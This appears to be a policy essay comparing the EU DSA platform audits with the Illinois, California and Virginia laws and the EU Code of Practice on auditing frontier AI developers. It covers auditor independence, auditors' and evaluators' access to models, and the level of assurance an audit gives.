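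The auditors avoided interpreting the law. In the Facebook audit, EY used the text of each DSA provision as its criterion and added "Management's definition" of vague terms where Meta had supplied one. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and its report left the definition of ambiguous terms to Meta. Holznagel found no place where EY interpreted the DSA in substance or explained why one of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

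The choice of standard affected the audit results. Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Meta's threshold is seven infringements in a year, after which Facebook blocks the user's content in the relevant country for 24 hours. An auditor who accepts that definition checks whether Facebook acts after the seventh infringement, but not whether seven is too many. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that this option did not stay selected on Facebook and Instagram after a user chose it, but EY did not mention this as a problem.

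On systemic risks, the auditors mostly reviewed procedures. EY checked the criteria and thresholds YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk. The report does not show whether EY questioned the scores or formed its own view of the risks. Holznagel accepts that the task is difficult, since the DSA's risk rules are broad and the many "how" questions in Articles 13 and 14 draw auditors towards process. But he points out that the same articles also cover whether the platform identified its risks diligently and whether its measures are effective.

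The auditors also did little testing. To check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content, EY inspected one submission and saw that a confirmation had gone out. That check can establish that the confirmation system exists, but not how often it fails. Holznagel had hoped for tests with dummy accounts, different routes through the interface, and large batches of reports. Such large-scale testing had already taken place under Germany's earlier law on social networks.

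Some auditors skipped obligations, including the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG omitted six for TikTok. EY explained that the Commission was investigating the platform and might hold significant evidence that contradicted its findings. Holznagel rejects this argument because the DSA has no such exception, the platform can remove confidential passages before it publishes the report, and EY confirmed that Meta had cooperated fully. FTI Consulting did audit X's risk assessments during a Commission investigation, and reported that it had seen no evidence that X had carried them out "in a robust and effective way".

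EY has a better defence than Holznagel allows, because Article 8 of the audit regulation anticipates that an auditor may be unable to reach a conclusion with enough confidence, and requires it to explain why. But under Article 10, outside signs of a problem are grounds for reasonable doubt, which obliges the auditor to do more tests. An open investigation is surely such a sign, so EY should have done more tests before giving up.

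EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems. EY's reason was that algorithms may contain human biases or fail to work as intended, but Holznagel thinks these are reasons to look more closely. EY did inspect documentation and code for YouTube's recommender system, and found that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. This is a useful check on YouTube's honesty, but it doesn't show whether the recommender leads people to harmful videos.

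Holznagel did not read every report for his review, and he took most of his examples from EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube. Auditors may also have done work that they did not describe. FTI found many more problems at X than the accounting firms found elsewhere, but Holznagel notes that this may be because X complies less. His criticism of the criteria is the best supported, because EY's contract and report openly state the policy.

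Holznagel still values what the reports disclosed, because outsiders can now debate the 72-hour and seven-infringement benchmarks, which they did not previously know. For later rounds, he wants auditors to interpret the law, test more, judge risk assessments on their substance and seek outside views. He suggests that the Commission could treat a poor audit as the platform's own breach of Article 37, question an auditor's qualifications, support voluntary auditing standards or revise the audit regulation.

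### When the developer writes the standard

The problem of lenient audit criteria will be worse in Illinois than under the DSA. A DSA auditor who accepts a lenient benchmark is arguably making a mistake, because the DSA is still a separate standard to audit against. In Illinois, an auditor can accept a lenient framework and still do what the law requires. The auditor can check that the developer has addressed all ten topics and followed its own framework, but Section 10 does not require a judgment on whether the thresholds or safeguards are good enough.

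A developer can also change the standard by revising its framework, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material. The auditor in Illinois would presumably compare the developer's conduct with whichever version applied at the time, so a developer that expects to miss a commitment could weaken it first. A DSA platform can change its benchmarks too, but not the obligation they are supposed to measure.

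DSA auditors were supposed to judge the substance of risk assessments but, according to Holznagel, mostly didn't. Illinois audits will also focus on process, but by design, because Section 10 doesn't require auditors to judge substance.

Whether auditors test enough under the Illinois law will depend largely on the audit firms. The law requires a detailed assessment of internal controls and a description of the method but, unlike the European rules, does not require auditors to test the controls for every obligation. If a developer promises to block requests for help with nerve agents, an auditor could read the policy or send the model a few hundred such requests, and the report might describe either as an assessment of controls.

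Auditors could also decline to reach a conclusion about matters under investigation. The Illinois law makes no exception for such matters, but neither does the DSA. An audit firm could again refuse to give an opinion on algorithms. In Illinois, this would matter less where a developer promises to follow a procedure, such as a schedule of tests, than where it promises that a safeguard works, because the auditor can't check the second kind of promise without examining the system.

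There is still a decent case for letting developers write the standard. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the Code that finding the most effective methods for making these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". Legislators who wrote detailed tests into a statute would probably choose some bad ones and then struggle to update them. A developer knows its own models and can change its methods as it learns more.

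Developers' promises can also be easier to audit than a broad legal duty. A promise to run a specific test before every release leaves less to argue about than a requirement that mitigation be "effective", and an accounting firm that refuses to interpret the law could still check whether the developer kept it. In Europe, outsiders learned many of the platforms' benchmarks only from the audit reports, but a developer in Illinois must publish its framework, so outsiders can criticize a weak promise without waiting for the auditor.

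The weak point in this case is the developer's incentive to be vague. Once a promise is legally binding and an auditor checks it every year, a precise promise carries more risk for the company than a vague one, so a cautious legal department will advise replacing "will" with "may". Public criticism pushes companies in the opposite direction, but they have to weigh it against the threat of a penalty. SB 1047 dealt with this problem by requiring a protocol that a third party could check and that met the duty of care, but the Illinois law kept neither requirement.

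The EU's Code takes a middle course by letting each provider write its own framework but requiring that it be "state-of-the-art". In a yearly self-assessment, the provider must examine whether the framework is adequate as well as whether it is following it. The Code therefore has a better standard than Illinois, though its examiner is less independent.

California has since moved towards standards set outside the company. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which CIO Dive reported covers how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. In a bill analysis that year, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an "advanced safety standard" that a state agency would publish, with criteria for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum. An assessor using such a standard would not depend on the developer's wording,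 but the agency would have to keep the standard up to date.

### Homewood and colleagues' compliance reviews

Before Illinois acted, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) described how an outsider could check a developer against its own framework. It was written mainly for companies that would do this voluntarily. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

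Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which covers whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which covers whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. They deal only with compliance. A DSA audit combines the two for systemic risks, since the auditor must check that a platform assessed those risks and judge whether its measures are effective. The Illinois audit is much closer to a compliance review.

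Research on other kinds of audit suggests that employees perform better when they expect to be audited, and staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Some developers also decide how much risk to accept partly by looking at what their competitors release, so evidence that competitors keep their promises could reduce the pressure to rush. But employees may hide problems for fear of retaliation or lawsuits, and a reviewer who wants to keep a client may be too lenient.

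AI developers' safety frameworks contain commitments that nobody can check as written. OpenAI's first framework described its own risk thresholds as "speculative", and Google DeepMind expected its security measures to "evolve substantially". A reviewer could spend a long time deciding what such passages require, or report that it can't tell whether the company complied. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies replace optional wording with conditional commitments, such as consulting outside experts when a stated trigger is met. They also suggest that reviewers list the passages that need to be more precise, much as the audit clause deleted from California's SB 53 would have required.

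They describe three ways to turn a framework into something measurable:

- **Grade the commitments directly.** The reviewer marks each promise as met, partly met or not met. This is cheap and easy to understand, but leaves much to the reviewer's interpretation.
- **Translate them into controls.** Each commitment becomes an objective with specific policies or procedures that support it. If the objective is that the safety case (the developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough) remains accurate after release, the controls might be two named monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection.
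- **Grade the maturity of processes.** The reviewer places each process on a scale of five levels. For a promise to forecast dangerous capabilities, the lowest level might be little or no forecasting, and the third, a common target, consistent forecasts that managers use in their decisions.

Under one proposal, a company that wants to do the minimum would have its commitments graded directly in occasional reviews. A more ambitious company would be assessed against a simple set of controls every 12 months, and the most thorough would be assessed against a comprehensive set.

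Controls are probably the best of these options for a legally required audit, because two reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a meeting took place than on whether a company "solicits feedback". But in Homewood and colleagues' scheme, the company or a firm it hires would design the controls before the review. The developer would then write both its promises and the test of whether it kept them, which is even more control than Meta had over the criteria in its DSA audit. A sensible safeguard would be for the auditor to publish the controls it used and say where they demand less than the framework. The European rule that audit reports must describe the criteria would be a good model.

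Homewood and colleagues take little from the DSA. They cite DSA audits as an example of legally required audits, in contrast to their voluntary reviews, and as work in which the Big Four accounting firms have experience. Their methods come mainly from financial controls, including those under the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, and from international standards and the internal audit profession. The DSA audit regulation resembles their approach in relying on internal controls, most likely because both draw on the same accounting tradition.

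### One late test

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to test whether its model could help someone with biological weapons, and to finish these tests before releasing each major update. It offers the model in Illinois and the EU. Its search engine, which the Commission has designated under the DSA, also uses the model for its chatbot. In 2029 the company releases major updates in February, June and October. The February and October tests finish in time. In June the lead biologist is ill, and managers release the update on the 10th, two weeks before the tests finish. The model scores well below the level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

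Under the Code, an outside evaluator would examine the June model unless an exception applied. The evaluator might run its own biology tests in May and find that the model adds little to what a textbook offers. That finding would be accurate and useful, but the evaluator would have no reason to ask when the company's own tests finished, so it wouldn't report the broken promise. The company would have to record the lapse and the reason for it in its own yearly review of the framework.

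The Illinois auditor would compare the release dates with the test records and find that the June tests were two weeks late. It would have to decide whether this is a "material" deviation, a term that the law doesn't define. The company could argue that it was late once in three releases and that the result was harmless. The auditor should probably still call it material, because the promise was meant to ensure that the company knew the result before customers had the model, and in June nobody there did. Its report could find that the company "substantially complied" overall, then describe and explain the deviation and recommend that nobody be able to release an update until the biology team has signed off.

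The auditor should also read the report the company published with the June model. If it stated that the biology tests were complete, the company may have made a false statement about its compliance, which is a separate and more serious breach. If the company had amended its framework in May to allow tests up to 30 days after release, and had published the change with a justification, the tests would not have been late.

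Such an amendment would have been less useful under SB 1047, which separately required a developer to assess, before release, whether a model could cause critical harm. An auditor would have asked whether the company had enough other evidence on 10 June to make that assessment, regardless of what its protocol allowed. The auditor would also have had to report any non-compliance it identified, not only material deviations.

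A DSA auditor would start from the search engine and ask whether the new chatbot was likely to have a critical impact on the service's systemic risks, because if so, the company had to assess those risks before launch. If the late tests were an essential part of that assessment, the auditor could give a negative verdict on this obligation and note that the failure lasted two weeks, unless it considered the delay too small to matter. The auditor should also ask whether the company chose suitable tests and whether the chatbot's safeguards work in Slovak as well as in English.

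Going by the first round of reports, a real auditor might do much less. It might confirm that the company has a procedure for assessing new features and that the documents exist. If the Commission were already investigating the search engine's risk assessments, the auditor might reach no conclusion on them, as happened in the audits of Facebook and TikTok.

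## Who may act as auditor, and who chooses and pays

Under the DSA, the Code of Practice and the Illinois law, the company being examined chooses and pays its examiner. This gives the examiner a reason to please its client, which lawmakers try to counter by setting conditions on whom a company may hire. The DSA's conditions are the most detailed. The Illinois law has a few of the same ones, and the Code has hardly any. California now has two laws that regulate the auditors themselves.

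### The DSA's conditions

Article 37(3), which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, lets a platform hire only an organisation that is independent of it and has no conflict of interest. It rules out a firm if:

- it sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, or won't promise to refrain from doing so for 12 months afterwards;
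- it has audited the platform under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years;
- its fee depends on the result.

The first two conditions also cover companies connected to the platform, so Meta could not give its auditor consulting work through a subsidiary. The firm must also have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics, shown for instance by following a professional code.

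In the recitals of the audit regulation, the European Commission counts a wide range of work as non-audit services, including advice on governance or software, staff training, maintenance of the platform's systems, subcontracted content moderation and help with designing internal controls. Even a one-off outside test of a moderation system counts. Financial audits are excluded, so the firm that audits a platform's accounts may also audit its compliance with the DSA.

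The ban separates auditing from consulting less fully than the Counter Extremism Project recommended in its *Proposed Digital Services Act* (2021). It covers only work related to the audited matters, so an audit firm can sell a platform tax advice throughout the year. If the firm displeases the platform, it risks losing that income and any fee for auditing the accounts.

The platform checks these conditions itself, under Article 4 of the audit regulation. It should review its earlier contracts with the firm and write the independence rules into the new one. It can accept certificates, practical experience, academic work or earlier audits as proof of expertise, and the audit report should include the supporting documents. The yearly audit also covers compliance with Article 37 of the Act, which provides a later check. The regulation specifies which audit the auditor must examine, to avoid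 a conflict of interest.

When several firms share the work, each must meet the independence and ethics conditions individually, but they need the expertise only jointly. An accounting firm could team up with a human rights consultancy and a university laboratory that studies recommender algorithms. If the laboratory had helped build the platform's recommender six months earlier, it would have to leave the team. Under Article 7, the written agreement with the platform must state each member's responsibilities and who may sign the report.

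In the first round, most of the large social media platforms chose EY, KPMG or Deloitte, and X chose FTI Consulting.

### How the AI rules compare

The Code of Practice's conditions for an independent external evaluator cover only skill and confidentiality. They include no equivalent of the DSA's 12-month limits, ten-year cap or ban on result-based fees. An evaluator could therefore test the same developer's models for twenty years and advise it on safeguards between tests.

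This is easier to defend for a test than for an audit. An evaluator reports a measurement, the provider draws the conclusions, and the AI Office can compare the result with other evidence in the Model Report. But an evaluator who wants to be hired again may put less effort into finding out what a model can do. A low score on hacking tasks can mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator gave up early, and a reader cannot easily tell which.

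California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required an independent third-party auditor who followed best practices for auditors, and left further auditing rules to state regulations. Its audit clause did not limit how many years an auditor could serve or what other services it could provide to the developer, and it did not ban fees that depended on the audit's result.

The Illinois law is more specific. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make the fee depend on the result. The audit report must list the people who worked on it, any conflicts of interest they have and the firm's procedures for managing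 them.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the first condition as demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. The statute is looser, because a firm with no safety specialists on staff could qualify if it has contracted with some before. This suits a large accounting firm better than a small laboratory that has never performed an audit.

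The Illinois law does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer clearly counts. A large consulting contract might, since the auditor would lose money if the developer went elsewhere, but a court could also decide that being paid for work is different from having a stake in the client. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* repeats the statutory phrase without saying whether it covers such contracts. If it does not, an auditor could design a developer's internal controls and assess them a few months later. The requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" may prevent this, because accountants have their own independence rules, but the DSA forbids it outright.

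| Safeguard | DSA | Code of Practice | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on other services | None related to the audit for 12 months before and after | Not among the conditions | Not in the audit clause | Only if they create a "financial interest" |
| Limit on consecutive years | Ten | Not among the conditions | Not in the audit clause | None |
| Ban on result-based fees | Yes | Not among the conditions | Not in the audit clause | Yes |
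| Competence | Risk management and technical skill | Expertise in the risk and experience in testing models | Best practices for auditors | Demonstrated competence, including experience with safety specialists |
| Who checks before hiring | The platform | The provider | The developer | The developer |

The ban on result-based fees is the closest match between the Illinois law and the DSA, but it is poor evidence of borrowing because accountants have long had similar rules. The Illinois wording is closer to California's than to the DSA's. Illinois's SB 315 forbids a developer to "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results" of the audit. California's SB 813, signed two months later, uses the same words about verification organisations, so American drafters were evidently still copying from one another in 2026.

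### California's two laws and Virginia's study

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The two laws regulate auditors but do not require any developer to undergo an audit.

SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organisation", meaning an AI auditor that the state has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application rules, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or ending it. The agency must consider whether an applicant:

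- can assess risks and identify the right metrics and methods;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest;
- is free from the control of the company it assesses.

Companies, academic institutions and non-profits can all apply for designation. A designated organisation may accept payment from the company it audits "at reasonable market rates". The limit on rates is useful because a company can buy an auditor's goodwill with a generous flat fee as easily as with a bonus. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

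The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. A committee analysis earlier in the year had described an "advanced safety standard" for AI systems, but the signed law does not contain it. The law sets requirements for assessors without specifying what a safe developer should do.

Under AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or perform a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by paying a fee and submitting its contact details, any certifications, a list of the laws it audits under and a description of its methods. The agency publishes this information, takes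 reports of misconduct from the public, and can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond.

Registered auditors must also follow independence rules. They may not evaluate a system, control or assessment that they designed or operated for the client. They may not assign anyone to the audit who worked on its subject at the client in the previous 12 months, and nobody on the audit may negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. Legislators dropped an earlier rule that would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months afterwards, so a lead auditor can sign a favourable report and apply for a job there days later.

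The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its own standards on independence and reporting if they follow the professional rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The firms most likely to perform large audits will therefore answer mainly to their own profession.

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the California package as a state licensing process. That description is generous, because a licence normally depends on proof of competence. Under AB 1405, an auditor must describe its methods, but the agency is not required to test them. Designation under SB 813 would test competence, but an auditor can work without it.

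A voluntary audit of the controls that a frontier developer uses to comply with SB 53 would probably be a covered audit, so the auditor would have to register. An audit done only for Illinois probably would not be covered if "state law" means California law. Either way, the Illinois audits begin in January 2028, a year before the registry opens.

Virginia has gone less far and has only ordered a study. Delegates introduced HB 797 in January 2026 as a licensing scheme. In a version summarised by the Virginia Public Access Project (2026), the state's information technology agency would have licensed verification organisations with the help of an advisory board. The law that passed gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a framework for these organisations is feasible, and required it to examine licensing only if it recommended a framework (Virginia General Assembly,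 *2026 Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step towards audit requirements. If she is right, California is building an auditing profession before it requires audits, whereas the EU and Illinois required audits and left companies to find the auditors.

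The rules would treat the same firm differently. Suppose a small testing company is paid to check a developer's new model for hacking ability in March 2029, and in September bids for the developer's yearly audit. Under the DSA's conditions it would have to wait until March 2030, because its tests relate to what the auditor will examine. In Illinois it could probably start at once, since a finished and paid job is hardly a financial interest in the developer. If the audit also covered compliance with California law, the company could not take on any part that required it to evaluate its own March tests. Under the Code of Practice it could go straight on to testing the developer's next model.

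The California rule seems the best fit for AI. Few organisations understand frontier models, and most of those that do gained their knowledge by working with developers. A strict 12-month ban would force many of them to choose between testing models and auditing the companies that make them, leaving the audits to firms that know less. The narrower rule prevents the worst conflict, which is auditors reviewing their own work.

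### Whether a company can shop for a lenient auditor

A company can invite several firms to bid, ask each one how it would handle vague duties, and hire the least demanding. Neither the company nor the firms have to lie. Each firm knows that the client will choose again next year, and that a reputation for strictness may drive away other clients too. Hartmann and colleagues warned of this "audit washing".

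The first DSA audits give some support to the worry that platforms can pressure the auditors they hire. Under a recital of the audit regulation, a platform should not use a contract to influence an auditor's methods or opinion. A clause in Meta's audit kept EY from interpreting the law, and if Meta asked for it, that seems to conflict with the recital. But EY may well have wanted the clause, since accountants tend to avoid giving legal opinions. In that case, it would reflect professional habit more than client pressure.

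X also chose and paid its auditor, FTI Consulting, and still got a harsh verdict, though one case can't settle whether this arrangement makes auditors lenient. The clearest sign of auditor shopping would be a platform replacing a strict auditor with a milder one, which could not happen in the first round of audits. Article 37 limits how long a platform may keep the same auditor but does not require it to explain why it dropped one early. American listed companies already have to announce a change of auditor, and applying the same rule to platforms and AI developers would cost very little.

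Some people see competition between assessors as an advantage. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which government sets safety outcomes, licensed organisations compete to verify whether AI systems achieve them, and companies opt in to gain trust and legal clarity. Competition could attract new specialists and reward better methods. But the verifiers' customers would benefit from an easy pass, so the reliability of the checks would depend on how strictly the state policed the licences.

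Under the early text of SB 813, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models for renewable three-year periods. If a certified model then injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek a lenient certifier. Legislators removed it, and under the signed law an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. Developers therefore have less reason to look for a lenient assessor, but they also lose much of the reason to hire any assessor voluntarily.

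Registration would help against dishonest auditors, because it gives employees and competitors somewhere to complain and lets the state penalise them. It would do little about leniency, because an auditor who interprets "we may consult experts" in the developer's favour has not committed misconduct.

Professional liability has a similar limit. The Transparency Coalition, which offered input on the language of the Illinois bill, argues that audit firms risk their reputation every time they sign an audit, and points to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But concern for its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving them, and the punishment came after investors had lost their money. A failure in frontier AI could be far harder to repair. Liability can also make audits narrower instead of stricter, since a firm that fears lawsuits can decline to give opinions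 on difficult questions, as the accounting firms did with algorithms in the DSA audits.

Rotation breaks up long relationships, and an auditor who knows that another firm will soon review the same files has a reason to be careful. But a ten-year limit is long in a field whose oldest safety frameworks date from 2023, and the company still picks the next auditor. A shorter limit might leave some developers with nobody to hire, since there are only a handful of developers and perhaps a handful of qualified firms. Illinois could reasonably begin without a limit, but should add one if the market grows.

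Of these remedies, only appointment by the state takes the choice of auditor away from the company, and that choice matters more than who pays. If a regulator assigns the auditor and the developer pays a fixed fee, the auditor has little to gain from pleasing the developer, but an auditor whom the developer chooses and the state pays still depends on the developer for the next contract. The Spanish Presidency's plan of October 2023 would have had the AI Office organise the compliance controls, and the June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have had a state body accredit the auditors, but neither provision survived negotiations.

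Taxpayers need not pay for appointed auditors. Morrison Foerster notes that large developers in Illinois must already pay a share of the state's administrative costs, and legislators could add audit fees to that charge. Finding an office that can choose auditors well would be harder. The Illinois agency in charge handles emergency management and homeland security, and may not know which firms can judge a safety framework. A developer would also have to open its most sensitive files to a firm it had not vetted, and a hostile government could deliberately appoint an unfriendly auditor.

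As a compromise, the state could keep a list of qualified firms and assign one at random, after letting the developer exclude any with a conflict of interest or poor security. California will have the start of such a list once it designates its first verification organisations, but SB 813 lets companies choose from it or ignore it.

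## What the auditor can see, and how firm the conclusion is

A DSA auditor has a legal right to see nearly everything relevant to a platform's compliance, and must give a verdict on each obligation with a high level of confidence. In Illinois, the auditor has a narrower right of access and gives a less firm verdict. Evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice may see more of a model's inner workings than either auditor, but they only report test results.

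### Access to the company and access to the model

Under Article 5 of the European Commission's audit regulation, a platform must give its auditor, "without undue delay", access to all the data the audit requires. This access includes personal data, internal documents, IT systems, testing environments, staff and premises. It also covers subcontractors, so if an outside firm reviews reported posts for the platform, the auditor can ask for the guidance its moderators use. The platform must provide employees who can run and explain the testing environments, and the auditor can ask for more information at any time.

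Auditors must also look for "misstatements", which the regulation defines to include errors and omissions, intentional or not, in a test environment that the platform supplies. If the test version of a recommender system left out harmful videos that the live version shows, that would be a misstatement. An auditor who distrusts the test version can examine the live service instead, for instance by collecting data from it automatically. Auditors must keep what they learn confidential, but Zornetta notes that under Article 37 of the DSA this duty must not "adversely affect the performance of the audits".

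The Code's access rule is mostly about the model. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), entitles outside evaluators to "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Depending on the risk and the type of test, this can include:

- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do;
- its chain of thought, meaning the reasoning it writes out before it answers;
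- its logits, the raw scores from which it picks each next word, and its activations and gradients, which show how the network computes an answer;
- the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and earlier test results.

The provider must also supply enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineering help to find bugs that make the model look weaker than it is. It may not store or analyse the test questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise the provider could train the model on the questions, and the next score would be meaningless. But the provider may weigh deeper access against the risk of theft, and the chapter lists the most revealing forms of access only "as appropriate".

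The Illinois law entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can forbid the auditor to take notes, copy documents or remove them, or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The law doesn't ban interference with the auditor's methods, and it has no equivalent of the DSA's rule that confidentiality must not impair the audit.

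An Illinois auditor's access to "materials" does not obviously include interviewing staff or testing a running model. An auditor who wants to interview the head of biological testing, or send the model a few hundred requests, may have to argue for it, whereas a DSA auditor would not. The Illinois auditor would have a good argument, because they must assess whether senior staff have real authority over safety, which is hard to do from documents alone.

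Allowing developers to ban note-taking is also hard to reconcile with "generally accepted auditing standards", since accountants have to document the evidence for their conclusions. Legislators evidently expected auditors to keep some records, because they exempted auditors' notes and work papers from public disclosure if the state obtains them. Letting the auditor keep its notes in a locked room at the developer's office would probably satisfy both sides.

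Suppose a developer promises that a filter blocks requests for help with nerve agents. A Code evaluator could test the model with the filter off, to learn how dangerous the model is on its own, and then with the filter on. If the model also powered a designated search engine's chatbot, the DSA auditor could demand a test environment and the filter's logs. The Illinois auditor could certainly read the developer's own test records, but might not be able to run a test.

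Like the rest of the Illinois audit duty, the access clause looks American in origin. It resembles the one in the audit clause deleted from California's SB 53, and it doesn't mention staff, premises or test environments, as a clause copied from the DSA probably would.

### How much access evaluators get in practice

The Code does not settle how much access is enough, because a provider can meet its definition of "appropriate" with best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access that correspond to these three standards.

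| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Questions and answers, including from versions without safeguards, and the chain of thought | System prompt, topics left out of training, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Also word probabilities, responses of the safety filters, and further training on the evaluator's data | Also a detailed account of the company's own test methods | At least 20 business days | A large jump in capability |
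| AL3, "more innovative" | Also full activations, gradients and safety filters | Also the make-up of the training data, and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the results |

The extra access in AL2 helps evaluators assess rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can also see the probability of each word can write out the answer and calculate how likely the model is to produce it. This works only for answers the evaluator can specify in advance, so it supplements ordinary testing.

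In practice, evaluators have had much less time than the Code suggests. The outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, and can often find only obvious weaknesses. They found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and no case of outsiders testing a closed model with the full internal access of AL3. Evaluators have also received little information. When METR tested an OpenAI model, OpenAI attested that its own results were not contradicted by METR's findings, which is much less useful than seeing those results.

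The short tests did not necessarily breach the Code. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 before the Code existed, and the Code gives 20 business days only as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. But a provider that now allows just a week to test for a new kind of risk would have trouble justifying it.

Companies have real reasons to limit access. An evaluator can work out a model's size from its word probabilities, and one who works for several developers may carry know-how between them. A long evaluation can delay a release, and the model may change in the meantime, so that the evaluators will have tested a version that nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, and that AL2 is "clearly within reach". Their argument is convincing for AL2, because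 companies had already given outsiders most of its elements at one time or another, but less so for AL3, which nobody had tried on a closed model.

The three standards are also partly circular. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods providers accept as best, so if they all accept weak methods, the lowest standard stays low. DSA auditors who start from platforms' own benchmarks have much the same problem.

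### What reasonable assurance requires

Accountants distinguish reasonable assurance from limited assurance. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance states positively that the information is correct in all important respects. Limited assurance takes much less work, and the auditor says only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. The DSA requires reasonable assurance for every obligation. Some critics of the draft rules wanted limited assurance instead, because few auditors had applied the higher standard to anything as hard to measure as content moderation.

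The audit regulation requires evidence that is relevant, sufficient and reliable, but gives no percentage. An auditor can calculate one from a random sample. Suppose an auditor draws *n* complaints at random and finds that the platform decided all of them on time. If the true share of late decisions is *p*, the chance of finding no late decisions in the sample is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor can be 95% confident that *p* is below the value that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/*n* for large samples. That limit is about 5% with 60 complaints and about 1% with 300.

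Good internal controls allow a smaller sample. Accountants often treat audit risk as the product of inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a wrong conclusion and sets inherent risk at the maximum, 100%. If it judges that the platform's controls would miss half of all errors, it can accept a detection risk of 10%, because 100% × 50% × 10% is 5%. It then needs a sample of 45 complaints with none handled late, instead of 59, to rule out a late rate above 5%. But if the controls are worse than the auditor thinks, the sample will be too small without the auditor knowing.

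According to Holznagel's review, EY checked that Facebook confirms receipt of reports by inspecting a single submission. That result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. EY has a defence, because auditors of IT systems commonly accept one correct result from an automated process. A program that sends receipts will keep sending them unless somebody changes it, so the auditor checks the program once and then checks how the company controls changes. This reasoning works for receipts, but not for a recommender system, whose output depends on each user's history, or a language model, which can answer the same question in different ways.

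### From 40 findings to one opinion

Suppose a platform has 40 obligations. The auditor concludes that the platform met 34 of them ("positive") and met another five but could improve ("positive with comments"). For the last one, the auditor finds that the platform's public archive of advertisements omits some of the dates the DSA requires. That conclusion is "negative", so under Article 8 of the audit regulation the overall opinion is negative too.

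A platform that failed only one of the 40 obligations, the one on its archive, would receive the same "negative" overall opinion as a platform that failed 30. If it repaired its archive but still had comments on another obligation, its next overall opinion would be "positive with comments", since a "positive" one requires 40 clean conclusions. Readers therefore learn little from the overall opinion and have to look at the individual conclusions. The auditor gives a separate opinion on each voluntary code of conduct the platform has joined, so a platform could pass on a code while failing on the law.

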